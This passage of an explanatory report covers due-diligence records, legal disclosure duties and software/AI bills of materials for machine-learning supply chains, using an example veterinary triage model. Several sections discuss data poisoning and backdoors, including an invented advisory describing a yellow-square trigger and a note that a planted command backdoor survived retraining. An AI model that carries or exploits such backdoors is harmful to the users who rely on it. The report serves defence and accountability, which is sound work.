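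| Exception and accepted risk | Company rules require the exact model behind any synthetic data. The maker of dataset C did not answer two requests. If that model is related to the base model, it could have passed on hidden traits. The company keeps dataset C because the trial model without it failed. Until the exception ends, a nurse must read every "routine" message within two hours. Owner: head of product. Expires on 30 September or at the next training run, whichever comes first |
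| Sign-off, 25 June | The test lead, who did not train the model, confirmed the results. The managing director accepted the risk and approved candidate 2 |
| Release check, 29 June | The weights in the customer package have the hash e5a9…6f18 |
| Retest if | The company changes the weights, data, system prompt or loading software; someone reports a problem with a listed dataset; a clinic reports a missed emergency; or 12 months pass |
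| Retention | Weights, data, tools and results, until five years after the last customer stops using version 2.0 |

A buyer can check that her copy's hash matches candidate 2's and that the pass marks were set before the results were recorded. She can't repeat test 4 on her own, because the company won't give out the clinics' messages. This is reasonable, both for privacy and because ISED advises holding back part of any test set to keep it out of later models' training data. The company could run the test while her auditor watches, or she could test the model on messages from her own clinic.

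The buyer should question the accepted risk most. The company keeps dataset C because the product works worse without it, but that doesn't make the data any safer. The clinic's patients depend on the nurse for protection, so the buyer needs to ask whether her own clinic can have someone read every message within two hours.

### How files go wrong

The most common temptation is to write up tests late, since release dates rarely move to allow time for writing. If somebody writes up a month of tests in one afternoon, the entries tend to share the same style and creation date, with no failures or half-finished notes. A stronger sign is an entry that mentions something that happened after its date, such as an entry for 3 May that mentions an advisory published on 20 May. Late entries can be genuine if each gives both the date of the test and the date of writing. Booth and colleagues recommend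 setting up tools to produce evidence as they run, which removes much of the temptation.

A team may test a different version from the one it releases, often by accident. Engineers test the full model and then compress it to run on cheaper machines, or someone rewrites the system prompt the night before launch. After compression, the hash in the test results won't match the released weights, or the released files will have a later date than the last test. A prompt change is harder to spot because the weights stay the same. ETSI recommends keeping a log of changes to prompts and other settings, and a reader can compare the last log entry with the test dates. The reader should also be suspicious if the file identifies the model only as "latest".

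Pass marks set after the results are often oddly precise. If a model scores 91.7 per cent and the pass mark is 91.5, the reader should look for a dated plan and check the pass mark for the previous release. Another sign that the mark was set late is a change of measure, for example from the share of emergencies found to overall accuracy. In the vet example, a model that called every message "routine" would find no emergencies but still be right 75 per cent of the time. If a pass mark is wrong and has to change, the file should give the old mark, the new one, the reason, and the result under each.

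Test data can leak into training when an engineer splits a dataset at random and near-copies of the same message land on both sides, or when a supplier sells the same records twice. Public test sets can also leak through the base model, whose training data the company may never have seen. The usual sign of a leak is a sharp drop in score on new material. If a model scores 96 per cent on a public test and 81 per cent on fresh questions of similar difficulty, some of the public questions were probably in its training data. The company can search its own training data for copies, but to check the base model it needs unpublished questions. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a similar approach for some image tasks, in which developers can test models on data they never see.

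Reusing a private test set causes a milder version of the same problem. If the company tries twenty models and releases the best, part of that model's advantage will be luck with those particular messages. Recording the number of runs in the file lets a reader judge how serious this is. The company can also save a second test set for the final candidate.

### Fitting the file to the stakes

A nine-person company can't test every product as if lives depended on it. Booth and colleagues suggest weighing risk, cost, feasibility and whether a practice applies. The worst plausible failure is a better starting point than the size of the company, because a small supplier may sell to a hospital. The next questions are who would notice the failure, how soon, and whether they could undo the damage.

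Two pages might be enough for the cat company's photo app. They would contain the hashes, a handful of tests with dated pass marks, the failures, the known gaps and a name. Even the smallest file should include these, because they take little effort to record and nobody can reconstruct them reliably later. The company could skip the planted backdoors and the outside testers.

The amount of testing should grow with the harm a rare failure could do. If a model gets all of 300 suitable test cases right, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1 per cent of similar cases. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 cases, all correct. If two vets each spent a minute on every case, labelling them would take 100 hours of vets' time in total. That may be excessive for a program whose mistakes a nurse corrects within two hours, but reasonable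 for one that decides alone which animals to treat first.

Higher-stakes products also need testers from outside the company. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the system, and ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A test lead whose bonus depends on the release date is not independent, even if she works in another department.

The stakes can change after release without any change to the model. If a clinic stops having a nurse read the "routine" messages, the managing director's reason for accepting the risk no longer holds, even though every hash still matches. The company should therefore put the nurse's check in its instructions to customers, ask them to report if they drop it, and add dropping the check to the list of events that force a retest.

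## Deciding what to disclose to buyers, regulators and courts

Regulators can legally demand some of a company's due-diligence records, and a court can order the company to hand over almost anything relevant to a lawsuit. Buyers mostly have only the rights they negotiate, so they should ask for the records before they sign a contract.

### What the laws require

This table gives the position in early December 2026. The fourth column lists only the third-party components that each law specifically covers.

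| Law | Record | Who can see it | Third-party components covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical file on data, outside models and tools, tests and security | Authorities, on request | Datasets, models and tools | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training content; technical documentation | Anyone (summary); the EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model (documentation) | Datasets | Since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
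| EU Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM and technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Code | From 11 December 2027 |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | Anyone | Datasets | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and incident reports | Anyone (framework); the state (incidents) | None | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Anyone (framework); the state (incidents) | None | From 1 January 2027 |
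| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Auditors and the state | None | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The cat company's app isn't high-risk, and neither is the program that sorts messages to veterinary clinics, though that program would be if it sorted human patients in an emergency.

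Providers of high-risk systems must use data that is relevant, representative and as complete and free of errors as possible, and keep records of how they put it together. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the required contents of the technical file, comes closer than any of the other laws to combining a pedigree with a due-diligence record. The provider must describe the origin, labelling and cleaning of its training data, and how it used or changed any pre-trained system from a third party. It must also include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the system also needs measures against data and model poisoning. But Annex IV doesn't require file hashes or an SBOM, so even an accurate description of a dataset could leave a regulator unable to tell which copy the provider used.

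Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the technical standards were late, and an amending regulation in force since 27 July postponed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Contracts and guides from before July may still give the old dates.

The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build on. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, though models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have a later deadline (European Commission, 2025). In the public summary, a provider names its large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text or pictures. It can describe smaller datasets in general terms, so a few hundred poisoned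 documents could easily come from a source that the summary doesn't name.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whatever their risk, so it would cover the cat company's development kit. Manufacturers must list at least the top-level dependencies in the SBOM, which is less than CISA recommends, and they don't have to publish it or give it to customers. The SBOM probably doesn't have to include training photographs that never leave the company. Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, including open-source ones. One part of the Act, the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, has applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026.

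California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers of any size to publish the sources or owners of their datasets, roughly how much data they used, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. They must also say whether they bought or licensed the data and whether they used synthetic data. The law doesn't require them to disclose whether anyone checked the data for tampering.

The other three state laws apply to the largest developers and deal mainly with catastrophic risks. New York will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November 2026, while California allows 15 days. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of these developers. None of the three requires an inventory of outside datasets or code, but an auditor might ask for one if the developer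 has promised in its safety framework to vet suppliers.

### What suppliers owe the companies they supply

A company that builds a high-risk system often depends on facts that only its suppliers know. Under the current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the company and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages them to publish model cards and data sheets, but they don't have to. The exemption is reasonable for a volunteer who posts a free dataset, but it often covers the components whose history is hardest to trace, and the company using them still has to complete its technical file.

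The written agreement covers only the supplier and the maker of the high-risk system, but a supplier may have suppliers of its own. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) argues that each company in the chain should collect the information it needs from the one before it. The paper would limit the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This is practical, because a company can't make an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about. It also suits large suppliers that would rather not answer questions from companies they don't deal with. The series that published the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. If a direct supplier doesn't ask its own suppliers for the information, the maker never receives it. The contract should therefore require the direct supplier to ask, and to pass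 on any refusal.

A separate rule applies when a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If a hospital adapted the veterinary program for human patients, the hospital would take on the provider's duties, but the program's maker would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The maker could avoid these obligations by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn the program into a high-risk system. A small company should probably include that restriction in its terms unless it is willing to provide this support.

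### What government buyers ask for

Until 23 January 2026, US government agencies had to obtain a standard form before using certain third-party software, in which the producer attested to its own secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement in a memorandum. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

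Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may continue to use the form, and they may require by contract that suppliers provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, Vought advises them to ask for an SBOM of the system as it actually runs, which would help an agency that uses a model over the internet. The memorandum doesn't mention training data. It refers to CISA's 2025 draft on SBOMs, so anyone copying from it should substitute the final version of July 2026.

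Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the rescission as a shift to requirements that differ from agency to agency. A supplier may now have to complete several questionnaires instead of one form. The old form was weak evidence because suppliers were vouching for themselves, but every agency asked for it.

Defence purchasing rules also have gaps. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI system that recommends targets and an ordinary flight-planning program through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. For each of five concerns, they judged whether the rules gave a purchasing team explicit guidance, partial guidance or none.

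The guidance for the targeting system covered testing explicitly but everything else, including data governance and traceability, only partially. The rules do not clearly require a record that links each release to its dataset versions, training settings, weights and dependencies. Without that record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a wrong target resulted from poisoned data, a tampered model or a flaw in the code. For the flight planner, ordinary version control was generally enough.

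One researcher made all the ratings, and both programs were invented, so the study can't show how often real projects lack these records. A supplier could apparently satisfy the written rules without linking a release to its data. Some program offices may ask for that record anyway, but a purchasing team that wants it should require it in the contract.

### How a file works in a negligence case

Most American lawsuits over a harmful AI product will probably include a claim of negligence, which means carelessness that injures someone. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the injured person has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her injury by doing so. She has to show that each point is more likely true than not.

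Suppose the veterinary program marks a message about a poisoned dog as "routine", and the dog dies before anyone reads it. The owner sues the nine-person company that made the program. American law generally treats a pet as property, so her loss is property damage, which qualifies as an injury. The company is unlikely to win by arguing that it owed her no duty, because modern courts recognise a broad duty not to create unreasonable risks for other people.

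The argument would mostly be about what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Not knowing about a common technique is no excuse, and an unpaid hobbyist has to meet the same standard as an expert. But the law doesn't expect anyone to apply research before it becomes established practice. A company that never compared file hashes would be hard to defend, while one that didn't look for traits passing invisibly between models would be easier to defend because nobody has a settled way to find them.

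The company's file would help here because it shows that the company set its pass marks in advance and rejected a candidate that failed. Without the file, the engineers would have to reconstruct this from memory, perhaps years later, and the owner's lawyer would point out that they had an interest in remembering it favourably.

Some American courts also compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. The released model missed 16 of 500 urgent messages, or 3.2 per cent. If a clinic receives 1,000 a year, the model will miss about 32. If one in ten of those leads to a loss of $2,000, the expected loss is $6,400 a year. If a nurse could prevent most of that loss for $3,000, failing to provide for one would look careless. The owner's lawyer would find the 3.2 per cent figure in the company's own test results.

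Following industry custom is good evidence of reasonable care but not proof, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most other owners didn't supply them either. Choi thinks the standard for doctors and lawyers may suit AI better for now. Under that standard, courts consider only whether someone departed from accepted practice in the field, and more than one practice can be accepted. Official guides such as ETSI's would then help show which practices are accepted. The drawback is that if all developers kept poor records, poor records would meet the standard.

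The harm also has to be foreseeable, at least in its general nature. An attacker's involvement doesn't necessarily excuse the developer, because courts have sometimes treated hijacking as a foreseeable risk. After two compromises of LiteLLM in one year, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected malware in a popular package. It would have a stronger argument if a customer had retrained the model and changed its behaviour. The hash in the release record would show whether the weights were still the ones the company released.

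### When the file contains an ignored warning

The same file could also lose the company the case. The veterinary company accepted a dataset of unknown origin on condition that a nurse read every "routine" message within two hours, and that exception expired on 30 September. Suppose nobody renewed it, a clinic stopped the nurse's checks in October, and the dog died in November. The owner could read out the entry that names the risk, the safeguard, the expiry date and the person responsible, so she wouldn't need an expert to show that the company should have known about the danger. Evidence that a company knew of a danger and disregarded it can also support punitive damages, which a court adds as punishment.

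LiteLLM staff marked an exposed key for cancellation but never cancelled it. This is a real example of this kind of entry, though not one from a court case.

American rules of evidence make patchy records especially risky. A company can normally use its own records in its defence if someone with knowledge of the events recorded them at about the time they happened, as a regular practice. The other side can use the company's statements against it without meeting those conditions. If engineers write up their tests only when they have time, the record may therefore help the other side more than the company.

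Writing nothing down, which some managers think is safer, leaves the company with no evidence of care, and the warning will often survive in an email anyway. It is better to require that, for every warning, either somebody fixes the problem or a named person accepts the risk and gives the reason. A court may agree that accepting a small risk was reasonable, but a warning that nobody answered is harder to defend. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records, and deleting them can bring separate penalties. Copying a lawyer into the test results doesn't make them confidential.

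If the program's mistakes drive away a clinic's customers but injure nobody and damage no property, many courts will treat the loss as purely economic and won't let the clinic recover it in negligence. A clinic that wants compensation for lost business needs a contract clause that provides it.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. This helps people who can't find out what happened inside a company. It also gives the company a reason to use whatever it knows about preventing harm, since it will pay for the harm whether or not it was careful. Choi replies that this works only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. If they don't, strict liability is just a penalty for releasing the product. He adds that this may give people who think AI isn't ready for release a good reason to prefer strict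 liability.

Under a negligence rule, a company benefits from recording its precautions but is tempted to leave out its doubts. Under pure strict liability, a written warning is less dangerous because liability does not depend on what the company knew, but a careful test report is also useless as a defence. Companies would still want pedigrees, to identify the responsible supplier and recover some of the money. Under either rule, a developer may try to move risky work, such as cleaning datasets, to outside contractors and then deny responsibility for it.

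The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids part of this problem. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company can therefore lose a case because a file is missing, even though its carelessness isn't in question. American courts could get a similar effect in negligence cases by more readily assuming that missing records would have counted against the developer, if a careful developer would have kept them. That seems a better way to encourage honest records than either pure system.

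### The lawsuits against Mercor

The breach at Mercor, which came through LiteLLM, gives an early idea of who sues after a supply-chain attack. The first plaintiffs were people who had worked for Mercor, not the AI developers that bought its data. HR Dive reported that independent contractors who had helped train other companies' models filed at least four class actions in federal court in northern California in April 2026, saying the breach had exposed their personal information. By 23 April there were at least seven suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

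SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports that the contractors' claims include negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment. Data breaches are an exception to the rule against suing for purely economic loss, so the negligence claims may get further than a clinic's claim for lost customers would. The contractors would still have to show that Mercor was careless and that more care would have prevented the theft. Lock files and installation logs from 24 March could matter a great deal, because they would show whether Mercor had pinned its version of LiteLLM and how the malicious version was installed.

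*Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet, 2026) reports that one of the suits also seeks to hold LiteLLM and the security audit firm Delve liable. If courts allow claims like this, auditors will need their own due-diligence records showing what they examined before approving a client.

The breach hurt Mercor commercially before any court could have ruled on it. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and by July Mercor had lost that business because of the breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). But Mercor was also in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion, so the breach does not seem to have deterred investors.

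### Reasons to keep records private

Developers often object that a detailed record would give away trade secrets, since a competitor could learn a lot from the exact mixture of datasets, the filtering rules or the name of a good supplier. This is a fair reason to keep some details from the public, but a much weaker reason to refuse to answer a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The AI Act protects trade secrets, but Article 25's express protection covers the duties of a system's original maker and not the written agreements with suppliers. Schnurr points to a recital that extends the principle to those agreements, but recitals only guide how courts read a law, so suppliers should put their own confidentiality terms in the agreement.

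Privacy is a stronger objection, because the people in the records didn't choose to be there. A pedigree may name volunteers or labellers, and a test log may contain customers' messages. The company can usually replace names with codes and keep the key separately. It should also decide in advance how to handle requests to delete personal data. EU rules generally require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, but they don't require keeping every name.

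Listing datasets can also invite copyright claims. A developer that names a collection of pirated books gives the authors evidence for a lawsuit, while a competitor that used the same collection without disclosing it may avoid one. Secrecy doesn't make the copying lawful, but an undisclosed list will come out in court only if somebody sues. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts honest developers at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for a law that makes every developer publish the same kind of summary.

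The last worry, that an inventory will guide attackers, is easy to overstate for code. The people who put malware in LiteLLM didn't need a list of its users, because the users downloaded the malware themselves. Attackers can also identify many packages by examining the finished product. An SBOM could save a determined attacker some time, but it also saves time for defenders, who have more products to search.

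Disclosure is riskier for data than for code, because an attacker could use a list of future downloads to choose which expired domains to buy, or test poisoned data against known filter settings. A developer can safely publish the hash of a dataset whose contents are final, but it should keep future downloads, filter settings and unrepaired flaws confidential.

### Four copies for four kinds of reader

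Schnurr suggests three channels for information about AI components: publication, private exchange between companies, and disclosure to a regulator or trusted third party. Adding the company's own file gives four tiers. The veterinary company might divide its records among them as follows.

| Copy | Readers | Contents | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Purpose, version, main datasets and licences, known limitations, a contact for security reports | Suppliers' names, detailed test results |
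| Buyer's copy | Customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement | SBOM, dataset pedigrees with hashes, tests and pass marks, failures, known gaps, accepted risks | Clinics' messages, labellers' identities, filter settings |
| Regulator's copy | Authorities with a legal right to it, or an auditor both sides trust | Everything in the buyer's copy, plus suppliers' contracts, full test logs and unrepaired flaws | Legal advice, personal data the reader doesn't need |
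| Internal file | Named employees | Everything, including weights, test data and the key to the labellers' codes | Passwords and signing keys, which belong in a separate secure store |

A buyer can't judge the risk of poisoning without knowing roughly where the data came from, so a security pedigree should include some information about sourcing, although Schnurr lists sourcing among the details that may be too sensitive for buyers to see. The supplier could give the buyer the type of source, the collection dates and the hashes, and let an auditor check the names and contracts. The supplier's contract with the buyer can set out the auditor's role. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the buyer is harder, since Schnurr finds no separate legal basis for it in Article 25.

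The buyer's copy should include accepted risks, even embarrassing ones. A clinic won't know to provide a nurse unless someone tells it that the veterinary program depends on one. If customers can protect themselves from an unrepaired flaw by changing a setting, the company should also tell them about the flaw, privately and as soon as it knows which setting to change.

Every copy should come from the internal file, with details removed but nothing reworded to sound better. If the public summary described the training data as "fully traced" while the internal file listed a dataset of unknown origin, the company would have created evidence of deception. The company can also publish a hash of the internal file, adding a random value before hashing, as for private data. A court could then confirm years later that the file it received was the one that existed at release. Each later revision needs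 its own hash and date.

The company also has to send some information without waiting for a request, because a buyer won't know to ask about a dataset that its publisher withdrew yesterday. The contract should name a contact on each side and list the events that require a notice, such as a withdrawn dataset, a malicious package or a change to the model. The company should keep a copy of every notice and record the time it was sent, because a customer who suffers a loss may claim it never received the warning.

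## How well software bills of materials transfer to machine learning

When a security advisory names a flawed package, the buyer of an ordinary program can search its SBOM for that package. If the package is listed, she installs a fixed version, and if it isn't, she can ignore the advisory. This relies on four assumptions: each component has a stable identity and version, the list is complete, somebody publishes known flaws where she can look them up, and replacing the component removes the flaw. These assumptions mostly hold for code libraries, but less reliably for model files. The last one fails for training data, because replacing a dataset doesn't remove the flaw from a model that has already learned from it.

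### Identifying a component

Package indexes give each release of a code library a name and a version number, but CISA says there is still no universal way to identify software and advises SBOM authors to list every identifier they have. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions that researchers have written several papers on problems with names and identifiers alone.

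A hash identifies a model file just as precisely, but one model can circulate as many different files. Compressing a model or converting it to another format produces a file with a new hash, though the copy may give almost the same answers as the original. In Erfan and colleagues' study of 97,940 generated AIBOMs, 269 models shared the top score, and many of them were redistributed or compressed versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. If the maker of one of these well-known models announced a flaw and published the original file's hash, a buyer with a compressed copy would find no match, so she needs an entry that names the original as the copy's ancestor.

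A buyer has no file to hash when a model runs on its maker's servers. CISA warns that cloud software can change so often that a new SBOM for every change might overwhelm both provider and buyer, and suggests that snapshots could help. For a hosted model, a buyer could ask for a dated snapshot and a notice whenever the weights change.

Datasets are harder to identify than software packages because developers mix them. A program contains a specific version of a package, such as 4.2.1, but a developer might take 40 per cent of a dataset, merge it with two others and remove the duplicates. The result has a new hash and often a new name. For image datasets, hashing each picture separately solves much of this problem, except where somebody has resized or compressed the pictures.

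The official definitions were clearly written for programs. CISA lets authors leave out non-code files, and it defines the hash field for an "executable component artifact", which doesn't describe a folder of photographs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group uses the same phrase for a model's hash, although its example is a hash of the weights, which are plain data in a format like safetensors. The group describes a dataset's hash as covering "the dataset file", but a large dataset may have thousands of files. Developers should still hash their models and datasets, and state which files each hash covers.

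### Listing everything

A tool that runs during the build can record nearly all the packages in a program. Outsiders can check part of that record by analysing the finished program, but they will miss some components. The summary of RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), a recorded conversation, mentions 360,000 Java packages with undisclosed vulnerable code. The conversation's sponsor sells supply-chain tools, so the figure deserves some caution.

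Nobody can recover a comparable list of training datasets from a model's weights. Some tests try to detect whether a model was trained on particular texts, but the one in the AIRS pilot did only modestly better than guessing. A buyer therefore depends on what the model's maker discloses, and on what the makers of any earlier models it was built on disclosed to that maker.

This undermines one of the main uses of an SBOM, which is to rule out a flaw when the flawed component isn't listed. If a publisher withdrew an image dataset that wasn't in the cat company's SBOM, the company could only tell its customers that it didn't know whether they were affected, because the maker of its base model might have used that dataset.

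A complete list of a dataset's contents is possible but can be impractically long. Describing each of the five billion or so pictures in LAION-5B with CISA's eight component fields would take about 40 billion entries. It makes more sense to list the dataset as one component and link to a separate file with the address and hash of each picture. This keeps the SBOM short, but anyone checking whether any pictures came from a particular website has to search the linked file.

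Another problem is that CISA's definition of a dependency excludes training data. Since July 2026 it has meant a component that another component needs to operate, and a trained model still works after its developer deletes the training data. The G7 definition is broader and includes a component that is "largely derived" from another, but it refers to software components. The G7 list also has no separate element for recording which dataset trained which model, so if a product has two models and five datasets, a reader might have to guess which datasets trained each model. CycloneDX and SPDX can both record this link, and developers should include it.

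### Looking up known flaws

For code, the lookup works well, because a program can compare public advisories with a company's SBOMs every night.

This system also covers some of the risk from model files. The PyTorch flaw that let malicious model files run code has a CVE number, so a search for the affected PyTorch versions will find it. Backdoors in the weights don't fit the system as well. The G7 list includes an element for known vulnerabilities in a model or system, but its example is a fixed link to the provider's own security page. A buyer with models from 40 makers would have to check 40 pages, and a maker who planted a backdoor would be unlikely to disclose it there. The list also recommends package URLs as model identifiers, which a shared database could use to match reports with products.

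The G7 elements for datasets don't include vulnerabilities. Some public catalogues cover more than code. The AI Vulnerability Database, for example, covers failures in models, datasets and whole AI systems. But an SBOM tool can match a report automatically only if the report gives a hash or other identifier for the affected copies that the SBOM also contains. The problem with LAION-5B became known through a university report and the publisher's withdrawal of the dataset. Developers who want to learn of such cases have to follow the news and publishers' pages as well as search databases, and they should record where they looked.

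An advisory for a poisoned dataset would also need to contain more than a name and version. Here is an invented one for the cat company's training photographs:

> Version 1.0 of the dataset contains 300 pictures of dogs that have a yellow square in one corner and are labeled "cat". The attached file lists their hashes. Datasets that include any of these pictures are also affected, whatever their name. A model trained on the pictures may classify anything with a yellow square as a cat. Version 1.1 leaves the pictures out, but switching to it does not repair a model already trained on them.

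Publishing this advisory would carry a risk that most code advisories avoid. The maker of a code library can often release the fix and the advisory together. Here, attackers could learn the trigger from the advisory, and every model trained on the photographs would remain vulnerable until its developer retrained it. The publisher could first send the details privately to known users and publish only the hashes, but it probably doesn't know who most of a free dataset's users are.

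### Replacing a bad component

An engineer can usually fix a flawed code library by installing the corrected version, rebuilding the product and rerunning the tests. Even in software, replacing the code doesn't undo all the damage. People who removed the malicious LiteLLM releases still had to change the passwords that the malware had stolen.

Poisoned training data damages the model itself. Sherman describes a model's weights as partly a by-product of its training and testing data. If the cat company deletes the poisoned photographs from its machines and from its SBOM, the model will still treat a yellow square as a sign of a cat, and the SBOM will no longer name the dataset that caused the problem. A dataset should stay on the list for as long as anyone uses a model trained on it, with a note if the developer has deleted the files.

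Further training on clean data doesn't reliably repair a model trained on bad data, since the command-issuing backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted largely survived it. Retraining from weights that were never trained on the bad data is safer.

The work needed to remove poisoned data depends on where the data entered. If it is in the cat company's own photographs, the company can go back to the base model it downloaded and repeat a fairly short training run. If it is in the base model's training data, the company can't retrain the base model itself, so it has to wait for the model's maker to do so or switch to a different base model, and then repeat its own training and all its tests. Saved copies of the weights can reduce the work. A developer who trained on dataset A, saved the weights, and then trained on dataset B can return to the saved copy if B turns out to be bad. If the developer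 mixed A and B from the start, there is no copy trained on A alone.

Bad data is much easier to fix when it wasn't used for training. If the test photographs are bad, the company can replace them and rerun the tests, because the model never learned from them. Some products also look up documents while answering a question, and deleting a bad document stops it from influencing later answers, provided no other copies remain. Friedman and Leiserson want AIBOMs to cover testing and lookup data as well as training data. Each dataset entry should state how the developer used the data, because that determines whether deleting it will help.

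A developer can also replace a whole model, and copying the new file takes only minutes. A corrected code library normally works like the old one apart from the fix, but a different model may make different mistakes on any input, so the old test results don't apply to it.

### What 97,940 generated AIBOMs contained

Even a well-designed AIBOM is only as useful as the information people put in it. Erfan and colleagues measured how much information was available for models on Hugging Face. From 2,942,466 public model records, they kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran an OWASP tool that reads the model's page and files, writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format and scores its completeness out of 100.

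The mean score was 54.3, but the results in the score's five categories suggest that the average AIBOM was less complete than that number implies.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic details of the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
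| **Total** | **100** | | **57.00** |

The total is higher than 54.3 because the tool deducts 5 per cent from the score if five or more important fields are missing. Taking 5 per cent off 57.0 gives 54.2, so the deduction probably applied to nearly every model. The lowest score in the study, 46.6, fits this explanation because a model with the worst result in every category would have 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the deduction.

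The required fields are the name and version of the file format, a serial number and the version of the AIBOM itself. None of them covers how the model was made, and the tool can fill them in even if the model's page is blank. They account for 20 of the 57 points, or 35 per cent. Some of the other points come from facts that the hosting site supplies, such as the model's name and download address. The average model scored less than 8 points above the worst-documented one.

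Only 39 per cent of the AIBOMs named any dataset. About 73 per cent had a licence, 17 per cent listed technical limitations and 10 per cent had a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had something in the description field, but it was placeholder text in all but 211 of the 97,940.

The tool may have caused some of these gaps. The fields for intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics were empty in every AIBOM, although some of the nearly 98,000 model pages very likely covered at least one of these topics. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected which fields appeared. The study's results therefore reflect both what the pages documented and what the tool could extract.

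The figure for datasets also depends on which models are counted. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declared their training data, but they did not limit their study to models with more than 100 downloads. About 84 per cent of the models in the newer study generate text, so its averages are weak evidence about image models like the cat company's.

The score measures whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true. If two publishers train models on the same pirated books, and one leaves the dataset field blank while the other names a respectable dataset it never used, the second gets the higher score. Naming one of twenty datasets also scores the same as naming all twenty. A buyer who wrote a minimum score into a contract would reward suppliers for merely filling in fields. She would do better to specify the fields she needs and the evidence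 she expects for each.

A link to a research paper in a model's AI bill of materials (AIBOM) may help a reviewer decide which models to examine first. A dataset was named for 65 per cent of models whose AIBOM had such a link, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The paper may also describe the data in more detail than the AIBOM does.

### Whether anyone uses the lists

Evidence that people make SBOMs is much easier to find than evidence that recipients use them. Friedman and Leiserson report that the makers of more than 24 tools signed up to present at a CISA event in 2024, and that one company's tracker listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations in June 2026. These figures count products and rules, and a customer could receive an SBOM under one of those rules and never open it.

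Friedman, who spent years promoting SBOMs inside the US government, told RedMonk that the companies that once sold only SBOM tools have all changed direction. He said they realised "the point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM". This suggests customers wanted help acting on the data, but it is one expert's impression, and he advises the company that sponsored the conversation.

A manufacturer can comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act without giving its customers a software bill of materials (SBOM).

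There is even less evidence on AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). Friedman and Leiserson know of at least two open-source projects that generate them, several companies that sell them, and more than one major contractor that claims to produce them internally. But they describe the practice as nascent and market demand as immature.

A company's security lead can test its records by picking a code library at random and timing how long it takes to find every released product that contains it. She can then do the same for a dataset and the released models trained on it, including models built on a base model that was trained on it. If the first search takes ten minutes and the second takes three weeks, the company's SBOMs are working for code but not for data. A buyer could ask a supplier to run the same test and share the results.

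### The argument over AIBOMs

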